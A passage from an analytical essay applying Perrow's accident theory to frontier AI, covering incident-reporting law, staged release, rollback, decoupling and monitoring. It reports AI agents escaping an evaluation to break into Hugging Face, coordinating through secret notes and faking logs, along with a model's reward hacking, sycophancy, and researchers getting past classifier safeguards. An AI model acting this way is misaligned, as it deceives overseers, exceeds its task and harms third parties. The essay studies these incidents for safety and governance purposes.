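Developers therefore have good reason to work on a model's values, but they also have to check whether the training worked, which may be getting harder. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read that reasoning may miss more of what the model is doing. The team is developing ways to inspect a model's internal activity directly. Until these methods are reliable, a developer can't safely give a model more access just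 because its values seem good.

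## Is frontier AI an error-inducing system?

When a developer finds that a model's training has gone wrong, it has to decide whether to delay the release. That decision depends partly on what the company stands to lose, so the six conditions that Perrow drew from aviation and shipping are a reasonable checklist for frontier AI. Much of the recent evidence concerns an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. Agents escaped from one of its evaluations and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to a hacking test.

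### Experience with the scale and the critical phase

Developers have a great deal of experience with chat assistants, which huge numbers of people use every day, but much less with large groups of agents. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents found a message board where agents were leaving one another secret notes, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI had intended most of its agents to stay isolated from one another during training and testing, so it can't have had much practice in supervising a group like this. Perrow's condition therefore holds for chat assistants but not for large groups of agents.

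In aviation the critical phase is take-off and landing, but for a model it begins well before release. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, happened during internal testing. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, note that one of the models involved was unreleased and that researchers had turned off the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking. They expect developers to keep using their most capable models internally first, sometimes with fewer safeguards than the public versions have.

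An airline with 1,000 flights a day gets 2,000 chances to practise take-offs and landings. A developer that releases a model every two months gets six chances a year to practise releases, and each model is new. Developers can partly compensate by testing a model thousands of times, and they sometimes slow down. Fortune (2026) reports that within weeks of disclosing the attack, OpenAI paused some internal work on a coming model, Astra, because it might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. That decision counts in the company's favour, but the industry still has little experience of this phase.

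### Reports of errors

Perrow's third condition is that the industry collects information on its errors. Three American states and the European Union now require developers to report some of their errors. KPMG describes the state laws as similar, and IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says New York amended its law in March 2026 to align it with California's.

| Law | What developers must report | Status in December 2026 |
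|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury may be imminent | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same kinds of incident, within 72 hours | Enacted in December 2025, due to take effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The same kinds of incident | Enacted in mid-2026 |
| European Union, AI Act | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models, without undue delay | Duty since August 2025, with enforcement due from August 2026 |

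The American laws are a poor way to learn about near misses. Arnold and Llerena explain that the three states define a critical safety incident by the same four categories, three of which require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A developer may not know whether an incident meets these conditions until someone has investigated it, but a report is meant to start that investigation.

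The attack on Hugging Face was the law's first major test. A California official told a legislative hearing in August that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The committee's chair said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law. Such a threshold leaves out near misses. None of the thousands of close encounters near Reagan National Airport before the collision hurt anyone, so a rule that required reports only after harm would not have covered them.

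A much lower threshold might overwhelm the state with paperwork, as happened to the NRC before Three Mile Island. Arnold and Llerena suggest asking for brief reports on a wide range of incidents and detailed reports on a few, and letting companies combine and anonymize reports of minor incidents. At present even a serious incident produces little information. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that a report in Illinois needs little more than the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a short description. California's law, as reproduced on the legal database Counsel Stack, bars the state from publishing anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity. This precaution is sensible, but it may remove the details another developer would need to avoid the same mistake.

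AI companies have begun to disclose incidents, mostly without being legally required to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* is a public page with updates for July, August and September 2026, and Anthropic and Meta have described incidents of their own. But Reuters later linked OpenAI to an undisclosed incident in May, in which agents hijacked a German website. Perrow advised organizations to reward people for reporting errors. AI companies have nearly the opposite incentive, because a company that volunteers information attracts more scrutiny than one that keeps quiet.

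### Who bears the harm

Chief executives fly, so they share the risk of a badly run airline. AI executives share some risks too. Their companies are among the heaviest users of their own coding agents, and a global catastrophe would harm the executives too. But a danger everyone shares gives a company little incentive to be careful if its executives believe a competitor would take the same risk anyway.

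Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test. According to KQED, it detected the intrusion and stopped it without help, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, adds that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible.

The law does little to shift such costs back to the developer. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) puts the maximum penalty under SB 53 at $1 million per violation. For a hypothetical company with revenue of $10 billion a year, that is less than an hour's revenue. The penalty is also for breaking the publishing and reporting rules, not for the harm itself. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators gave up liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against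 them. Victims can still sue under ordinary law, and California's attorney general is investigating the attack, but this is still the condition that frontier AI is furthest from meeting.

### Control over staff, users and agents

Developers control ordinary users fairly well. They can suspend an account or change a model for everybody at once, while no shipping company can change how all its captains behave at once. Developers lose this control when they publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because anyone can then download and alter the model.

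AI companies have looser control over their staff, which may be a good thing. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies have signed a letter calling for slower development, and some researchers have resigned publicly. Kroll and colleagues observe that leading experts are scarce enough to choose employers that seem serious about safety. Employees who stay and complain have less protection. Winshell (2025) found in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to SB 53 had narrowed who qualified for protection.

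Perrow had people in mind when he wrote about control over members as a condition, but AI agents now do some of an organization's work. In the OpenAI case, agents ignored the limits of their task and faked parts of their activity logs. A sailor who did that would face a court martial, but a developer can only retrain or restrict the model. The industry meets this condition for hosted products but not for downloadable models or its own most capable agents.

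### Regulators, auditors, insurers and researchers

Frontier AI has many outside organizations around it for such a young industry. They include several state agencies, the European AI Office, Britain's AI Security Institute, non-profit evaluators, and many academics and journalists. Arnold and Llerena point out that employees of OpenAI and its competitors also publicly raised many of the best questions about the attack. This condition favours the industry if we only count organizations.

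Few of them can compel a company to do anything. Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the attack because OpenAI let them, on terms that an airline couldn't set for a crash investigation. OpenAI limited them to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular behaviour in May. They also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, or how well it had investigated and corrected the problem.

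Illinois will require independent audits of large developers every year. California has recently passed laws to set up independent verification organizations and a register of AI auditors, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). In November the state's advisers went further and recommended mandatory outside testing, wider incident reporting and a power to order an emergency shutdown, but these are still proposals. The federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* explains.

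Outside experts can soon become insiders. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) advises California on implementing SB 53. One contributor has since joined Anthropic, an adviser to the project has joined OpenAI, and another contributor works for the state office that receives incident reports. Such moves spread expertise but make it harder to find critics who have never worked in the industry and won't later join it.

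Insurers could also pressure developers, provided they expect to pay for accidents. Perrow describes a large reinsurance company that found it could earn more by moving premiums between currencies than by preventing fires. It cut its inspectors and insured riskier buildings to collect more premiums. The extra fires cost it less than it gained, and the public bore the rest of the harm. An AI insurer would have even less reason to inspect a developer that was unlikely to be held liable.

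### The developers' case

Developers can reply that they disclose more than most hazardous industries did at the same age. They publish safety frameworks for managing severe risks, and system cards that report each model's test results. California law now requires some of this disclosure. According to Brookings, each company must review its framework every year, and the framework must describe the company's internal governance, independent assessments and plans for responding to incidents. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. OpenAI has also asked California to strengthen its law (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

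Outsiders can use these documents to compare what a company promised with what it did, but the documents are less useful if the company can change the promise. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies, has warned that many of them are quietly retreating from their safety commitments.

Frontier AI may also benefit from being concentrated in a few companies. A regulator can watch them more closely than thousands of shipowners, and they can more easily agree on common rules. Three state legislators assumed such agreement was possible when they called for an industry-wide safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Aviation supports the argument, since two companies make most large airliners.

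Perrow thought concentration usually made disasters worse, because it gives companies political power as well as size. His example is the financial crisis of 2008. American law once kept commercial and investment banking apart, but from 1999 one firm could do both, and the riskier business came to dominate. Warnings went unheeded for years because the firms were making so much money. A small number of AI developers would be easier to oversee, but only if the overseer had enough power to do it. They would also be better able to weaken the rules, as the lobbying over SB 53 suggests.

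Frontier AI lacks at least one of the six conditions, so by Perrow's strict rule it is not error-avoiding. Whether it is error-inducing depends on the activity. For hosted chat assistants, "error-neutral" seems fairer, because developers have long experience, see many of the mistakes and can correct every copy. Internal work on new models looks more like shipping, because the pressure to move quickly is strong, outsiders may bear the losses, and companies largely decide which failures to disclose. This classification is rough, since the six conditions come from only a few industries. Legislators could change most of the features it depends on.

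### Who takes the blame

A car's crumple zone protects its occupants by absorbing the force of a crash. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the system and its designers. Kroll and colleagues apply her idea to a 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona. The automated system had failed to recognize her as she wheeled a bicycle across the road. Prosecutors charged the car's safety driver with negligent homicide.

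The National Transportation Safety Board found that the driver had been looking at her phone, so she was not simply a scapegoat. But the Board also faulted Uber for poor oversight of its drivers and for failing to guard against complacency, and it attributed both to an inadequate safety culture. People are bad at watching a machine that nearly always works, and relying on them to do so is a design decision. Kroll and colleagues expect the same problem in hospitals, where a nurse who fails to catch a chatbot's dangerous advice may be blamed for it.

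No human was directing OpenAI's agents when they attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI first treated the attack mainly as a security problem, then concluded that the models had resorted to "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". This may well be correct, but it faults the model where earlier accident explanations faulted the operator, so better training becomes the natural remedy, much as it did for operators after Three Mile Island. It doesn't explain who approved the test environment or why nobody stopped the agents earlier. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, write that an internal team had seen an agent using a message board in late May.

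Besides blaming the models, OpenAI said it needed better security during tests and better monitoring, and the attorney general's investigation may yet reach the people who made the decisions. Customers who run agents themselves are more exposed to blame. After the deletion at PocketOS, people online blamed the founder for giving the agent so much access, although the companies that supplied the tool and the model had decided how easily the agent could delete things.

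### Hazards that people already knew about

The sighting in May fits the main argument of Kroll and colleagues, that people usually knew about the hazards behind disasters such as Chernobyl and *Challenger* but did not act on them, for social, political and economic reasons. They reject the idea that these disasters were freak accidents caused by unforeseeable interactions. One of their examples is Silicon Valley Bank. Its risk department ran a test showing that higher interest rates would endanger the bank, and then changed the assumptions in its model. The bank collapsed about two and a half years later, after rates had risen.

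This supports Perrow's argument about power more than his argument about complexity. It is also vulnerable to hindsight bias, because Kroll and colleagues chose famous disasters, and a large organization always has more warnings than it can pursue. A fair test would count how often people ignored similar warnings and nothing happened. But a message board that agents were not supposed to have is a fairly specific warning, and OpenAI could have looked into it with little effort.

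Kroll and colleagues, like Silbey, warn that a company can't install a safety culture as if it were an operating system. For example, a company might appoint an official critic to question its safety claims, but experiments with devil's advocates have found limited effects when the dissent isn't genuine or colleagues regard it as a formality. A critic also needs independence, information, protection from retaliation and some influence over the decision.

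Their more promising example comes from the software industry. Engineers who keep large websites running often agree on an "error budget" with managers in advance. If the target is for a service to work 99.9 percent of the time, it may be down for about 43 minutes in 30 days. Once outages have used up those minutes, new features have to wait. Managers can usually override the rule, but they have to explain themselves afterwards, and the engineers deliberately make overriding it burdensome. This works partly because a company loses customers when its website is down. Kroll and colleagues conclude that where safety conflicts with a company's interests, the commitment has to come from outside, for instance through regulation.

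## Staged release, rollback and decoupling as structural remedies for AI

An error budget takes effect regardless of what managers prefer at the time, and Perrow wanted his own remedies to work in much the same way. In the 1999 article that proposed breaking dangerous systems into units joined by monitored links, he also advised engineers to prefer clumsy, robust designs to elegant, sensitive ones. They should build safety measures in from the start, because those added later cause a disproportionate share of accidents. Organizations should reward people who report errors, and make it somebody's job to be sceptical and imagine the worst case. His most important proposal, in his view, was to give outsiders a larger role in accident investigations. Some of this is close to ordinary safety-culture advice, so even Perrow's list does not neatly separate structural remedies from cultural ones.

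Besides keeping failures local, separate units are easier to test, as Perrow noted in 2012, because engineers don't have to test the whole system at once. AI developers can't easily do this inside a model, because a single neural network does the whole job. But they can put divisions around it. Staged release separates the first users from everyone else, rollback keeps an earlier version ready to replace the current one, and decoupling separates the model from the systems it could damage. If a faulty model does harm at a steady rate, the total is roughly

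harm = users exposed × harm per user per hour × hours until somebody stops it

Staged release reduces the number of users exposed to a fault, decoupling reduces the harm to each user per hour, and rollback reduces the number of hours the fault lasts. Total harm is the product of these three quantities, so cutting each to a tenth would cut the harm to a thousandth. This calculation is little help with a single irreversible act, which is finished before anyone can roll the system back.

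### Staged release

OpenAI made staged release well known with GPT-2, a language model it announced in February 2019. It feared that people would use the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, to mass-produce deceptive text, so it first published a version less than a tenth of that size. Larger versions followed in May and August. The full model came out in November, when OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. Between releases, the company had a few months to see how people used the latest version. But it published the weights every time, so it could withhold larger versions but could not recall the ones it had already released. GPT-2 looks harmless beside current models, and the caution now seems excessive, though nobody could have been sure of that in early 2019.

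Developers now mostly vary who gets a model and with which safeguards. In June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model under two names (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went only to vetted partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking. Less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered a model of this class too disruptive for any existing safeguards and had given it to only a handful of organizations, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Such a quick change could be a sign of drift. Anthropic can reply that it doubled the number of people working on safeguards in the month before launch.

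The early stages can be very short. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 for a limited set of organizations, and Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that paying customers would get it "in the coming days". If 200 organizations each gave a new model 1,000 tasks a day for five days without a serious failure, the 3/*n* rule would put the rate of serious failures probably below 3 in a million tasks. If the public then gave the model 50 million tasks a day, there could still be up to 150 serious failures daily. The first users may also be more careful than later ones, and harm that takes weeks to develop won't show up. OpenAI partly allowed for this by staging Astra's abilities separately. Under the plan in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced cybersecurity work at first.

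A developer trains, tests and uses a model internally before any customer receives it, so no release plan for customers would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI has since made internal use a stage of its own. In August it paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also describes a new alignment evaluation that can block internal use. Internal use is probably the most valuable place to put a stage, but it is also the hardest for outsiders to check, because the company designs the test, runs it and decides what counts as passing.

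Governments sometimes set the stages instead. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington asked OpenAI to limit an earlier model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. Utah and AI companies have agreed in advance on stages for systems that prescribe medicine. The first pilot, from Doctronic, covers renewals of existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. Physicians check the system's output in real time for the first 250 patients and after the fact for the next 1,000, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. A second pilot, from Nolla Health, began in October 2026 and covers new prescriptions for acne. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients and reviews decisions after the fact up to the 500th patient. After that, physicians check only a sample.

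These numbers are small. If 100 patients pass without a serious error, the true error rate could still be about 3 percent, and after 500 such patients it could be 0.6 percent. But the physicians can count the AI's mistakes before anyone takes the medicine, which is much better than waiting for injuries. If the AI chose wrongly for 5 percent of patients, the physicians could expect to find about five mistakes in the first 100. The number of patients should be a minimum, since reaching the 100th is no reason to relax if the physicians have been correcting mistakes throughout.

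The Doctronic pilot also raised the question of who can stop the process. In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and it strongly recommended that the state suspend the programme immediately. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a physician was still reviewing every refill. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the programme was continuing seven months after it began. The state's answer was reasonable for the first stage, but it would be much weaker later, when a mistake could reach a patient before a physician saw it.

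### Rollback

In spring 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because it had become sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the sequence:

- On Thursday 24 April the company began to send out the update, and by Friday every user had it.
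- Over the weekend staff watched how people were using it, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong.
- Late on Sunday they changed the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation, which reduced much of the harm.
- On Monday 28 April they began to restore the previous version. This took about 24 hours, because they wanted to avoid causing new faults.

The cause looks rather like one of Perrow's unplanned interactions. The update combined several changes that had each seemed beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. One of them rewarded the model in training according to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

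Some expert testers had said before the launch that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, so the company went ahead. It later called this the wrong decision. The small trial was itself a staged release, and it failed because it measured users' approval, which flattery tends to increase. A larger trial would probably have given the same misleading result with more confidence.

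OpenAI then added sycophancy to its pre-launch tests and planned an optional trial phase for volunteers. It also promised to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when the metrics looked good, and to give more weight to what testers notice. The sycophancy test works the same way whoever runs it, but the promise about testers depends on whether the next manager is willing to disappoint colleagues who are ready to launch.

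Developers can also roll back a model before anyone outside the company uses it. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and piling up caveats to win a reward intended for honesty. Engineers went back to a copy saved before it had learned these habits, changed the training tasks and resumed training. Losing three days was a small setback, but the company rolled back the model only because somebody noticed the notes and thought they mattered.

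Withdrawing a model altogether can be even quicker. On Friday 12 June 2026, three days after the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everybody. It thought the order was a mistake, because weaker models already available could find the same software flaws. Fable returned on 1 July with an additional classifier. The episode suggests that switching off a hosted model is technically easy, but that it is hard to decide who may order it and on what evidence.

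Rollback restores the earlier model but does not undo the effects of the newer one. Someone who quit a job on a flattering chatbot's advice does not get the job back. If customers have adapted their own software to the new version, returning to the old one can also cause new problems.

A developer also cannot recall a model whose weights it has published. The Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November. For those twelve days, Moonshot could have corrected or withdrawn the model for everyone. Since then it has been able to change only the copies it runs itself. This loss of control is serious if the model turns out to be dangerous, but it also benefits users. A business running its own copy can keep working through an outage, or through an order like the one that removed Fable 5, because its copy is outside the central control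 that lets a developer correct every copy at once and lets the developer or a government stop them all.

### Decoupling

Decoupling matters most for agents that can change live systems, because their first serious mistake may be permanent. The simplest form is to limit an agent's permissions, which reduces complexity by removing some of the ways the agent could affect other things. For example, an agent with read-only access to a database can't delete anything there, no matter what it misunderstands.

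Permissions fail when somebody sets them wrongly and no other safeguard is in place. In three incidents Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, Claude models gained access to real computer systems during security tests because an outside organization's test environment was mistakenly open to the internet. Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, when it needed several.

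Delays and limits loosen coupling. In the earlier example of the online shop, a cap of 100 refunds in any hour would have stopped the refund agent within ten seconds, after 100 refunds instead of 24,000, even with the same agent and monitoring. But the cap would also block legitimate refunds when the shop recalls a popular product and owes thousands of customers money. An employee then has to raise the cap, and after doing so a few times may leave it high. Spending limits have the same weakness, as do approval requests if people stop reading them.

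A second provider, or staff who can still do the work by hand, makes a failure less damaging for an organization that depends on a model. When Fable 5 was suspended on a Friday evening, a company that had built its work around it lost it without warning for nearly three weeks. Older Claude models remained available and were enough for many purposes, but they would have been little help in an outage like November's. Manual fallback protects against every provider failing at once. It is also the easiest protection to lose, because staff forget skills they never practise, and paying them to practise looks wasteful in any year without an outage.

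Some of these ideas are much older than current AI, and an accident with ordinary software shows what they can achieve. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers around the world. About 8.5 million of them crashed, by Microsoft's estimate, disrupting airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but the crashed machines often could not stay running long enough to receive a correction, so technicians had to repair many of them by hand. Some customers had chosen to run a slightly older version of CrowdStrike's software as a precaution, but that setting did not cover this kind of update.

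A gradual rollout would have greatly limited the damage, though the fault would have been just as likely. If CrowdStrike had sent the update to 1 percent of those machines and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged rollouts for such updates.

Waiting between stages of a release works well for catching a crash, because everyone can see a crash at once. GPT-4o's flattery took a weekend to recognize, so an hour's delay would not have revealed it. Waiting can also be dangerous. CrowdStrike sent these updates quickly so that its software could recognize new kinds of attack, and every hour of delay leaves customers who haven't received the update exposed. An AI company faces the same choice between speed and caution when it wants to close a hole in its safeguards without breaking something else.

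### Somebody has to decide to pause

A spending cap works even if everyone in the company is careless, at least until somebody raises it. Staged release and rollback depend more on people's judgment, because somebody has to look at an ambiguous warning and decide to stop.

OpenAI has tried to make that decision easier. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that monitors models in training and sends an urgent alert to the safety, security and research teams if it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This is a structural improvement because it reverses the burden of proof that engineers faced before the *Challenger* launch. The people who want to continue have to show that the alarm is false, so a hesitant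 employee no longer has to persuade colleagues to stop.

But it lets people call an alarm false too readily. At Anthropic, automated monitors flagged flawed training tasks, and in some cases human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false positives, so the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. This could happen without anyone being lazy. If a team receives 20 alarms a week and 1 in 500 is serious, a reviewer who dismisses all of them will be right for about six months at a time. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning, which should help. Someone who halts an expensive training run also needs the same protection as a sailor who stops flight operations over a false alarm, and whether they get it depends on how managers respond the first few times someone halts a run.

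There is some evidence that the companies will pause training despite the drawbacks. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, and held back its largest planned training run for longer. Anthropic paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks after its own incidents. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that neither company is stopping altogether, and that Anthropic had resumed most of the work. Both companies were under public scrutiny when they paused, so the pauses are weak evidence of what either would do about a private warning.

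A better example is from April 2026, when Anthropic, months before its incidents, froze all changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month. Staff had been producing tasks faster than the company could check them. The company flagged more than 10 percent of the tasks for problems such as rewards that a model could win by cheating, and fixed those tasks before using them again. Anthropic has its own reasons to describe this favourably, but the freeze was costly and addressed a problem that outsiders could not see.

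### Safeguards that add complexity

Perrow's warning about safety devices also applies to these measures. Anthropic built Fable's additional classifier in about two weeks. In over 99 percent of cases, it blocks the method that the Amazon researchers reported, but it also interrupts harmless coding work more often. When it blocks a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. This is a sensible fallback, but a customer's software may now receive work from two models during one job, and its designers have to allow for that.

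OpenAI warns that Astra's safety checks can pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity work. Users of ChatGPT and its coding agent may be able to review the action and continue, but when a customer's own software runs the model through OpenAI's API, the task stops. This is usually only a nuisance, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a company's records may leave them in a worse state than if it had finished or never started, so the task's designer needs to plan for an interruption at any point.

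In the April freeze, Anthropic simplified its system as well as adding checks to it. The company had found that a fraction of its training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalized the model's written reasoning, which it tries to avoid because a model trained that way may learn to hide its real reasoning. The immediate causes were several wrong settings, and the underlying cause was code that had grown messy over time. Anthropic rebuilt the system so that every task had to follow an agreed specification, and each repaired task had to pass a new review before being used again. This is close to Perrow's advice to build safety in from the start, although Anthropic followed it only after the older system was under strain.

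Monitoring also uses a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20 percent to the computing used to run the monitored models. A company that cut this to 10 percent by checking fewer tasks would save money immediately and probably notice no difference for a long time.

### How competition wears away slack

Each of these measures takes time or money, and rivals may decide not to adopt them. A developer that releases a model every two months and pauses for two weeks loses nearly a quarter of a cycle. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that companies will invest too little in their ability to respond to failures, because they bear the cost while the benefit is spread across society. Mengesha finds that current safety policies concentrate on prevention, and that rollback, incident response and crisis management remain underdeveloped.

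The criticism seems too harsh for rollback within a single company, since OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o in a day and Anthropic switched off two models almost at once. It is more convincing about coordination between organizations. If a dangerous fault appeared in a model that hospitals, banks and power companies all used, it is unclear who would tell whom, or what would have to keep running while the developer replaced the model. People would have to settle these questions during the emergency.

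Mengesha also points out that Anthropic's policy lets the company lower its safeguards if another developer passes a dangerous threshold without them. This is understandable, because a careful company that falls behind may have less influence over how the technology develops. But it makes the slack in one company's system depend partly on its least cautious competitor. Anthropic distinguishes between pacing within a company and pacing across the industry, and has called for a lawful and verifiable way to coordinate the latter.

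Mengesha proposes a public registry in which AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would state in advance what they would do in particular emergencies. Each plan would name the trigger, the action and the resources set aside for it. A company might also post a bond that it would lose if the trigger occurred and it failed to act. Suppose pausing would cost a company $200 million, while continuing would cost it an expected $50 million because other people would bear most of the harm. A self-interested company would continue. A bond of more than $150 million would make pausing the cheaper choice, even if the company's executives didn't care about safety.

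The bond works only if the authority finds out that the trigger has occurred. For a model still used only internally, the authority would usually have to learn this from the company's own staff, including whoever had to decide whether the alarm was false.
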